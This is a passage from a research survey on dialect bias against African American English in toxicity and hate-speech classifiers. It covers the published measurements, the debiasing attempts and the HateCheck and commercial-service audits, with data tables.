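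The last row shows the opposite mistake, where the classifier classes a harmful tweet as normal. This happened to 30.5% of white-aligned tweets labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of AAE tweets with those labels.

Overall accuracy hid these differences. The Davidson classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, presumably because most AAE tweets in that dataset were labeled "offensive" and it predicted that label readily. Better annotation alone might not prevent this bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn and amplify a correlation between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels.

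The well-known finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive comes from a further test on tweets without toxicity labels. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's average probabilities for abuse were 24.6% and 11.4%. When Sap and colleagues compared authors by self-reported race, the ratio fell to about 1.5. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on the dialect model, though it includes many tweets by Black authors that are not in AAE.

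### The same pattern in five datasets

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to one or two datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets: the Davidson and Founta data, one by Waseem and Hovy (2016), a related one by Waseem (2016) that feminist and anti-racism activists labeled, and one on harassment by Golbeck and others (2017). They then applied each classifier to 1.1 million tweets by users of mostly Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by users of mostly white-aligned language.

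They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the reclaimed form of the n-word. The last column gives the ratio for those tweets.

| Dataset and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio, tweets with the reclaimed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Waseem: racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
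| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Waseem: both | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Davidson: hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Founta: spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets more often under almost every label. Even the classifier trained on the activists' labels predicted sexism twice as often for Black-aligned tweets. The spam result is harder to explain by annotators' views of rudeness. Sap and colleagues found that spam labels in the Founta data were slightly less common for AAE tweets, so the classifier may have been less accurate on the dialect in general.

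These figures are flagging rates, not error rates, because nobody had labelled the millions of test tweets for abuse. They also come from classifiers that researchers built, and Twitter did not disclose how it detected hate speech, so they do not show how many AAE posts the platform removed.

### Swearing, grammar or a real difference

The disparity shrinks considerably among tweets containing the same reclaimed word, which suggests that vocabulary matters a great deal. That word appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. For "bitch", the other word Davidson and colleagues tested, the shares were 1.7% and 0.5%.

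However, these two words cannot explain the whole gap between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of the former as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of the latter, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, those tweets could account for only about 3.5 points, or a quarter of the gap. Other swear words could account for some of the rest.

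Sap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by leaving out tweets containing each word in turn. Without the reclaimed word, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta data fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so the "hateful" label depended heavily on that word. The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.355 to 0.376.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested swearing more directly in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained newer classifiers, based on the language model BERT, on the Davidson and Founta data, then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share of tweets that the Davidson classifier flagged as hateful or offensive fell from 98.6% to 66.0%, and the share that the Founta classifier flagged as hateful or abusive fell from 95.7% to 56.5%.

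Swearing therefore caused many but by no means all of the flags. Some swear words probably remained, because a manual check of 50 rewritten tweets found that only 78% had both lost all their swearing and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed that replacing swear words reduced flagging, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the replacements they chose. Neither experiment shows how much of the gap between dialects is due to swearing, since that would require making the same replacements in white-aligned tweets.

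Harris and colleagues also looked at four groups of grammatical features, including the habitual "be" and multiple negatives. The Davidson classifier flagged 25% to 29% of the tweets with these features as offensive, compared with 28% of all AAE tweets. This is weak evidence that the features don't make a tweet more likely to be flagged, because every tweet in the comparison was likely to be AAE. A better test would compare each sentence with its equivalent in standard American English.

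In AAE, a swear word can be part of the grammar, so removing it also removes a feature of the dialect. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. In AAE, "his ass" can mean little more than "him", and speakers of the dialect do not regard the sentence as toxic.

The AAE tweets in these samples may also really have been more abusive. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, but said that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues could not rule out a real difference either. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that the vast majority of topics had no association with AAE. This is some evidence against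 a broad difference in content, though people can discuss the same topic with different amounts of hostility.

A real difference might explain some of the higher flagging rates, but it would not justify the false positives. It also cannot explain a change in score when only the form of a sentence changes.

### Film reviews and spoken interviews

Tweets are unusually informal, and most of the research had used the same dialect model. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested three toxicity classifiers and three sentiment tools, which rate how positive or negative a text is. They counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech with more than 1,800 entries, rather than inferring a dialect. They used 500 tweets, but also automatic captions from 634 YouTube reviews of acclaimed films and transcripts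 of interviews with Black and white speakers.

Their examples include pairs with no swearing. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Detoxify, an open classifier, scored them at 0.03 and 0.76, and a version meant to be less biased scored them at 0.02 and 0.53. These differences come from spelling alone, although a few chosen examples cannot show how common the problem is.

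For the full collections, they estimated how much the number of dictionary expressions affected each score after controlling for swearing, parts of speech and other features of the language. The table shows the statistically significant effects. A positive number means a worse score, except for Flair, where a negative number means a worse score.

| Tool | Tweets | Film reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
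| Perspective | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Detoxify | 0.18 | none | 0.18 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | none | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Vader (sentiment) | 0.09 | 0.06 | none |
| Flair (sentiment) | none | none | −0.94 |
| TextBlob (sentiment) | none | none | none |

Perspective was the only tool that gave worse scores in all three settings. On tweets, swearing affected its scores nearly four times as much as the dictionary expressions did. Vader and TextBlob, which use hand-written word lists and rules, showed little or no effect. The version of Detoxify intended to reduce bias still showed the effect in two settings.

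Resende and colleagues also paired sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more dictionary expressions in 77% of 243 pairs and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews, it had more in 48% of 568 pairs and fewer in 37%.

The interview results are weaker evidence about Black speakers than they might seem, because the dictionary expressions appeared about as often in interviews with Black speakers (0.96 per sentence) as in those with white speakers (0.97). The list evidently includes many expressions that both groups use. After controlling for the other features, the speaker's group had no significant effect on the interview scores. With the same controls, however, all three toxicity classifiers still gave higher scores to tweets classed as AAE.

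### Tests since 2025

The error rates above are historical because they describe older classifiers, but newer tests still find bias against AAE. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open classifier from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify. Its average toxicity score for AAE text was 1.8 times its score for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Ghimire argues that the threshold people choose does more harm than the biased score, because a seemingly neutral rule removes more posts in one dialect.

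Larger language models have similar problems. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several models rated sentences as more toxic and less professional in AAE than in standard American English. The sentences had the same content in both dialects, so a real difference in abuse cannot explain the result.

The bias also affects reward models, which score a chat model's possible answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on AAE texts, and often gave higher scores to versions in white mainstream English. They also steered conversations towards white mainstream English when the prompt was in AAE.

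These newer results are not false positive rates, so they do not show whether the gap between 46% and 9% that Sap and colleagues measured in 2019 has narrowed. Measuring it would require AAE texts with reliable labels for both dialect and harm, and Harris and colleagues noted in 2022 that no such dataset existed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits four current moderation models, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service, but on reclaimed slurs rather than the dialect as a whole.

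## Removing the dialect signal from toxicity classifiers

Relabelling a hate-speech dataset by hand is slow and expensive, so in 2020 and 2021 several teams tried to train fairer classifiers on the biased datasets they already had. One team tried to remove dialect from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet. Another changed the training examples and some of their labels, and a third added a separate classifier for AAE. All three used the Founta and Davidson datasets and relied on the dialect model by Blodgett and colleagues to decide which tweets were in AAE.

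### Adversarial training

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov) describes a network with three parts. An encoder H turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier C uses these numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary D uses them to predict whether it is in African American English (AAE). If no adversary could predict dialect from these numbers better than chance, the classifier could not be using dialect either. Each training example consists of a tweet x, its toxicity label y and a dialect label z, which marks the tweet as AAE if a dialect model assigns AAE a probability of at least 80%.

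In the first phase of training, the encoder and classifier learn to predict toxicity in the usual way, by minimising the prediction error L(C(H(x)), y). The encoder keeps whatever helps with this, including dialect. The second phase alternates between two steps for ten rounds:

- The adversary learns to recover the dialect by minimising L(D(H(x)), z).
- The encoder and classifier minimise α·L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α)·L(D(H(x)), 0.5).

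The last term is smallest when the adversary outputs 0.5, a coin toss. Rewarding wrong answers instead would not hide the dialect, because anyone could reverse a reliably wrong answer. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding dialect. Much larger values led to overfitting, and values near zero ruined abuse detection.

They measured false positives on AAE tweets from each dataset's test set and on 20,000 other tweets by AAE users. They assumed those 20,000 tweets were all harmless because only about 2% contained any of 20 hate-speech terms.

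| Training data and error | Own test set, before | After | 20,000 AAE tweets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta: abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Founta: hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson: offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Davidson: hateful | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The repair helped modestly on the Founta data, though overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the Davidson data it made things worse, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7%. Xia and colleagues point out that 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set had toxic labels, so the repair could show an improvement only on the 49 that didn't. That makes the result on this test set unreliable, but it doesn't explain why false positives also rose on the 20,000 other tweets. The training data may be a better explanation. If nearly every AAE example in it has a toxic label,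 the classifier has few examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

The method also left much of the dialect signal in place. The adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points, and after six to eight passes through the data, abuse detection also deteriorated sharply. Using several adversaries hid more of the dialect signal but did not reliably reduce false positives.

Even a large fall in the adversary's accuracy would have been weak evidence that the dialect signal was removed. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks until the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the same encoded sentences still recovered the writers' demographic attributes much more accurately than chance. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to remove such information.

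### Filtering examples and discounting known shortcuts

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues separated bias linked to particular words from bias linked to dialect. They used 86,000 Founta tweets, with "hateful" and "abusive" merged into one toxic label, and sorted the words that often trigger classifiers into three categories:

- Harmless identity terms, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim". Their presence had a correlation of only 0.04 with the toxic label.
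- Identity terms that can be offensive, mainly slurs, including reclaimed ones. The correlation was 0.26.
- Other swear words, which do not refer to a social group. The correlation was 0.67.

The first method they tested was a bias-only ensemble. A simple model sees only the suspect feature, such as the number of swear words, and trains alongside a large language model that sees the whole tweet. The ensemble combines their predictions as

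p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x)·log b),

where p is the large model's prediction, b is the simple model's, and g(x) is a learned weight for how far to trust the simple model on tweet x. When swear words alone give the right answer, the simple model already accounts for it and the large model has little left to learn from that tweet. It learns more from tweets where swearing is misleading. After training, the researchers discard the simple model.

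The second method filtered the training data down to a third of its size, using either of two techniques that don't need a list of suspect words. AFLite discards tweets that simple classifiers can easily label correctly. DataMaps records how confident a model is in each tweet's label during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard.

| Training method | F1, all tweets | False positives, tweets with swear words | False positives, AAE tweets | Flagging rate, Black authors ÷ white authors |
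|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 64.7% | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Ensemble, swear words | 85.6% | 43.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Ensemble, dialect | 92.3% | not reported | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| AFLite | 91.9% | 68.0% | 16.8% | 1.59 |
| Hard examples only | 92.6% | 62.0% | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Easy examples only | 91.9% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 1.94 |

The swear-word ensemble reduced false positives by a third on tweets with swearing, but accuracy on all tweets fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. The false positive rate on tweets with harmless identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. For slurs it stayed at 85.7%, though the pattern of results suggests this figure is based on as few as 14 harmless tweets.

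Zhou and colleagues tested the word and dialect repairs separately, so they don't give a false positive rate for AAE after the swear-word repair. Much of the dialect bias probably remains, because the ensemble discounts only the words it has been given, and AAE also has its own spellings, grammar and ordinary vocabulary. The large model is also still trained to reproduce annotators' labels, including any that mark harmless AAE tweets as toxic. Once the ensemble has accounted for swearing, other markers of dialect are among the few features left that predict those mistaken labels.

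The dialect ensemble, which targeted dialect markers directly, reduced false positives on African American English (AAE) tweets by less than one percentage point. Training on hard examples reduced them more, but it also increased the ratio of Black authors' flag rate to white authors', because flags on white authors' tweets fell proportionally more. The comparison between Black and white authors used 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race, and it relies on the assumption that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

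A further test checked for missed toxicity using 3,000 hand-written sentences, in which the toxic ones contained almost no swearing. Unlike the filtering methods, the ensembles detected more of this toxicity than the ordinary classifier did, but every model performed poorly.

### Relabelling tweets through translation

Since the labels seemed to be the underlying problem, Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting them automatically. They assumed that an AAE tweet and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave GPT-3 four example translations, had it translate the AAE tweets in the training set, and ran the translations through a toxicity classifier. If a tweet was labeled toxic but the classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to non-toxic. They then trained a new classifier on the corrected data.

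The procedure changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. False positives on AAE tweets fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the ratio between Black and white authors fell from 1.74 to 1.53. Both results were better than those of any other method. F1 fell by 0.7 points, to 91.6%.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of the changes, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 were wrong. Translation can soften an abusive tweet as well as change its dialect, and the tweet then loses a toxic label it deserved. Zhou and colleagues also warn that GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training and could add toxic language of its own. They present the method as a demonstration and strongly advise against using it in practice. They recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE or are experts in it.

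### A second classifier for AAE

In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) left the general classifier unchanged and added a second one. They first counted how often tweets in each dialect were labeled toxic, treating a tweet as AAE if the dialect model gave AAE a probability of at least 60%.

| Dataset | AAE tweets | AAE tweets labelled toxic | Other tweets labelled toxic |
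|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4,878 | 98% | 80% |
| Founta | 1,265 | 84% | 26% |
| Golbeck | 92 | 50% | 24% |
| Combined | 6,205 | 94% | 36% |

The combined set also includes the racist and sexist tweets from the Waseem and Hovy data. Pooling the datasets did little to balance the labels, because AAE tweets were mostly labelled toxic in the larger sources too.

Halevy and colleagues' system first runs a tweet through a general classifier based on BERT. Tweets classified as harmless pass. If a tweet is classified as toxic, the dialect model estimates whether it is in AAE. If so, a specialised classifier makes the final decision; otherwise, the toxic label stands. They trained the specialised classifier first to predict missing words in unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it would learn the dialect, and then to detect toxicity using only the AAE tweets in the labelled data.

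| Training data | AAE false positive rate, before | After | AAE miss rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Combined, toxic | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Combined, hate only | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points in each of the four tests. But the test sets contained few harmless AAE tweets, about 13 in the Davidson data and 17 in the Founta data. The average improvement in each was less than one tweet.

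The result for hate speech is more troubling because the share of hateful AAE tweets that the system missed rose from about half to about four fifths. A second classifier that can only cancel flags will tend to let more harm through. Halevy and colleagues put little weight on this test because the datasets define hate inconsistently and every classifier did badly. But when they reviewed errors, they found that two of the tweets the system wrongly passed were attacks on Black people that the dialect model had mistaken for AAE. The general classifier had flagged both, and the specialised classifier cleared them.

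### Scoring a repair on biased labels

All of these repairs aim to make a classifier disagree with biased labels, but the researchers had to test them largely on labels from the same annotators. A correct judgement can then count as an error, as it can in evaluations that used Perspective's scores as the standard. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 10% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson data are harmless but labelled toxic. Against these labels, a classifier that flags every AAE tweet would be 98% accurate on AAE, while one that judged every tweet correctly would be 90% accurate and would appear to miss about 10% of toxic tweets.

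Measuring the false positive rate avoids part of this penalty, but it covers only tweets that annotators labelled harmless. In the example, these make up 2% of AAE tweets, and the rate doesn't improve when the classifier clears the other 10%. Xia and colleagues therefore regard the measured rates as lower bounds on the true ones. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that F1 on these labels isn't fully reliable, so the small drop after relabelling may partly reflect better judgements.

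Halevy and colleagues read all 17 AAE tweets that their system had misclassified in one run. They judged that the annotators had mislabeled six of them (35%) and concluded that the measured gains probably understate the real ones. This is plausible, but the sample is small and the researchers were judging their own system's errors. They also read only tweets on which the system and the annotators disagreed, so they would have missed any harmless tweet that both called toxic.

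A classifier with a low false positive rate can still perform poorly. Halevy and colleagues tested a rival method, MinDiff, which penalises score differences between the two dialect groups. On the Founta data, its false positive rate for AAE was only 8.2%, but it missed 53% of toxic AAE tweets on average and its F1 was 43%.

Comparing how often a classifier flags each group requires no toxicity labels. By this measure, the second classifier made little difference on the combined data, where AAE tweets went from 2.85 to 2.78 times as likely to be flagged. But a ratio of 1 is ideal only if toxicity is equally common in both groups, and there is little reason to assume that in datasets whose creators searched for offensive words.

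### The need to infer a writer's dialect

These repairs all require guessing which tweets are in AAE. Adversarial training and relabelling require the guess only during training, and the finished classifier takes only the text as input. The system with a second classifier requires it for every post that the general classifier flags, so a platform using that system would be doing something close to classifying its users by race.

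*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* objects to using dialect as a proxy for race without knowing the user's background. For example, people can set up accounts that imitate a group to defame it. The survey favours dialect labels from people, or methods that do not need them. It also questions the repairs' assumption that the same text deserves the same verdict whoever wrote it. A better dialect model would not settle this question, because it could not identify the speaker.

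The guesses are also often wrong. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024) tested the Blodgett model on equal numbers of AAE and other tweets. The model identified 64% of the AAE tweets, and 73% of the tweets it classified as AAE were labelled AAE. At that rate, over a third of AAE writers would never get a second opinion. The test's labels were also inferred rather than assigned by linguists.

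Spliethöver and colleagues then took the opposite approach to adversarial training and taught a classifier to recognise dialect as an extra task, hoping it would learn to tell dialect from offence. On 45,000 posts from online communities, this reduced the false positive rate for offensiveness in AAE only from 37.2% to 35.4%. A version trained without dialect labels had the lowest rate, 33.1%. It learned five judgements together, including whether a post was offensive, whether the offence was intended and whether the writer belonged to the group being discussed. Training on more detailed judgements of harm may therefore help more than dialect labels, although the rate for other posts was still much lower, at 18.1%. The researchers say none of their models is ready for production use.

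### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

None of these studies reports using its fix on a live platform, and the problem persists. In Ghimire's 2025 test, toxic-bert flagged AAE tweets more often than tweets in standard American English at every threshold between the lowest and highest. The test assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and again relied on the Blodgett model to identify dialect.

The approach with the best recent results is to balance the training data. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, found that the success of simple fixes depended heavily on how researchers built the training set. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested this approach with filters for image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 prompts into AAE and four other varieties of English, and gave each translation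 the label of its original. They therefore knew which variety each prompt was in, and no annotator had to judge the dialect.

They first audited existing filters and found that NSFW-T, an open filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.4% of their AAE versions. Random typos that changed the text's numerical representation by the same amount had almost no effect on the rate of wrongful flags, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the gap. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless prompts in either variety, but it caught only 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English and 26.9% in AAE.

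Making every filter more lenient towards AAE would therefore be a mistake. Sabadin and colleagues argue that researchers should check how any remedy for one error affects the other.

Kim and colleagues then retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T on different mixtures of their prompts. When they trained it only on standard English, false positive rates for the five other varieties differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap was 5.2 points when 0.5% of the training prompts were in those varieties, and 3.0 points when every training batch also drew equal numbers from each group. With 1%, or roughly 40 prompts, the gap was 0.1 points even without balanced batches, and it disappeared when the training data contained equal amounts of all six varieties. Detection of harmful prompts stayed almost the same across varieties.

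This is a far larger improvement than any of the 2020 and 2021 repairs achieved, but the task was also easier. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, so the filter could distinguish them by subject and style. Most versions were over 99% accurate. The dialect text was machine-written, and no native speakers checked it. Kim and colleagues consider it impractical to collect fully balanced safety data for marginalised dialects, so they recommend balancing the training batches when only a few examples are available.

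## HateCheck and later audits: the same words used for harm and for harmless ends

The image-prompt filter that Kim and colleagues retrained had an easy task, because its harmless examples differed from the harmful ones in subject and style. Detection is harder when harmful and harmless texts share their most striking words. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a set of English sentences to test how well detectors handle such cases. Later audits have used these sentences, or the same idea, to test commercial services, guard models and detectors in other languages.

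### How HateCheck works

HateCheck borrows functional testing from software engineering. Testers check a program one function at a time, using inputs whose correct output they already know, and don't need to see how the program works. To choose the functions, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. They listed 59 candidate functions and kept 29, leaving out cases where people disagree about what is hateful, such as humour.

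Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, dehumanising descriptions, and hate expressed with a slur or a swear word. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble the hateful ones. In one hateful sentence, for example, a swear word expresses contempt for women, while in a harmless one the same word emphasises praise for an idea.

HateCheck defines hate speech more narrowly than Jigsaw defines toxicity. Its definition covers only abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one, so rudeness alone does not count.

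Röttger and colleagues produced most of the sentences by inserting slurs or the names of seven groups into 460 templates. Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 sentences. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728.

### Harmless swearing and reclaimed slurs

HateCheck tested four systems. Two were versions of the language model BERT, one trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets. The others were Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

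| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless negation of hate | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
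| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless sentences | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

SiftNinja's perfect score on harmless profanity means little, because it passed 91% of the hateful sentences too. The other three systems caught most of the hate that contained profanity and still passed nearly all the harmless swearing. Yet all four wrongly flagged most reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility.

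How a detector treats swearing depends on what its labels measure. Gröndahl and colleagues' curse-word test showed that Perspective's toxicity score penalizes swearing. Röttger and colleagues used a different Perspective score, for attacks on someone's identity, and it hardly ever flagged harmless swearing.

The BERT results also fit this explanation. Swearing caused many of the flags from Harris and colleagues' BERT classifiers, which were meant to flag offensive or abusive tweets as well as hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues merged every label except "hateful" into one harmless class. About 94% of the Davidson tweets then counted as harmless, including all those labelled merely offensive, so swearing no longer predicted the harmful label well.

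The results for individual slurs also depended on the training data. The Davidson model correctly labeled as non-hateful 17 of 19 sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word, but none of the 32 with either of two anti-gay slurs. The Founta model labeled none of the n-word sentences correctly, which fits Sap and colleagues' finding that the "hateful" label in the Founta data depended heavily on that word. There are only 15 to 19 sentences per slur, but a difference as large as 17 against none is unlikely to be due to chance.

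Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models partly follow simple keyword rules, such as treating slurs as hateful. The two BERT models share an architecture but fail on different words, so the difference probably comes from their training data. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that models have seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few slurs used in solidarity.

Keywords alone don't explain the failures on sentences that contain a harmful phrase but reverse its effect with the words around it. Perspective correctly passed only 4% of sentences that negated a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 16% of those that quoted hate to condemn it.

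HateCheck is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a detector works. Its sentences average nine words and give no information about the speaker or the surrounding conversation. A detector that passes one of its tests lacks the particular fault that test checks for, but may still fail on real posts.

### Reclaimed slurs in newer models

Newer language models still misclassify some of HateCheck's harmless sentences. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three small and medium-sized models on HateCheck without giving them any examples. Llama-3, the best of the three, misclassified 94% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. Melis and colleagues suspect HateCheck may have been in Llama-3's training data, which would make that error rate more surprising.

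They also tried different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. When they told another model, Mistral, that some offensive content isn't hate speech, its error rate on harmless look-alikes fell from 35% to 23%, but it missed more hate that was indirect or disguised by its spelling.

*Policy Over Purpose* examines reclaimed slurs more closely, using 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the community the slur targets labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that its author was also a member. The audit covers four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, with Perspective as a baseline. Their agreement with the community's labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, only Llama 3 did better than chance, scoring 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering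 "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than most of the systems tested.

WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, and this result is weak evidence of how well it does that, but it would be a poor choice for moderating posts. Adding a written policy statement that reclaimed language is not a violation raised the F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model also became more lenient towards abuse.

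This is difficult partly because the annotators could assume the author belonged to the group, while a moderation service that receives only the text cannot determine this.

There is much less evidence about reclaimed slurs outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out these slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, also omits them.

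### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries drawn from four datasets. The hate in Civil Comments (longer comments) and HateXplain (short posts) is mostly explicit. ToxiGen (largely machine-written) and SBIC (real posts) contain more implicit hate, such as stereotypes and insinuations without slurs.

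Each cell gives the false positive rate followed by the miss rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 |
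| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

The miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen appears to be a mistake, since the accuracy reported alongside it implies a rate of about 54%. With that correction, every service except Google's missed more than half of the hate in ToxiGen. Perspective missed three quarters of it and flagged almost no harmless text, so its low false positive rate on that dataset doesn't show that it can tell hate from harmless text. Google's service missed less hate but flagged far more harmless text. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

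To find out what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from HateXplain and ToxiGen. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a score by hiding words and measuring the change. The table gives the share of each service's sampled errors that fell into each category.

| Category | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
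|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| False positives: reclaimed terms | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| False positives: other harmless uses of slurs | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| False positives: harmless profanity | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| False positives: neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Misses: implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |

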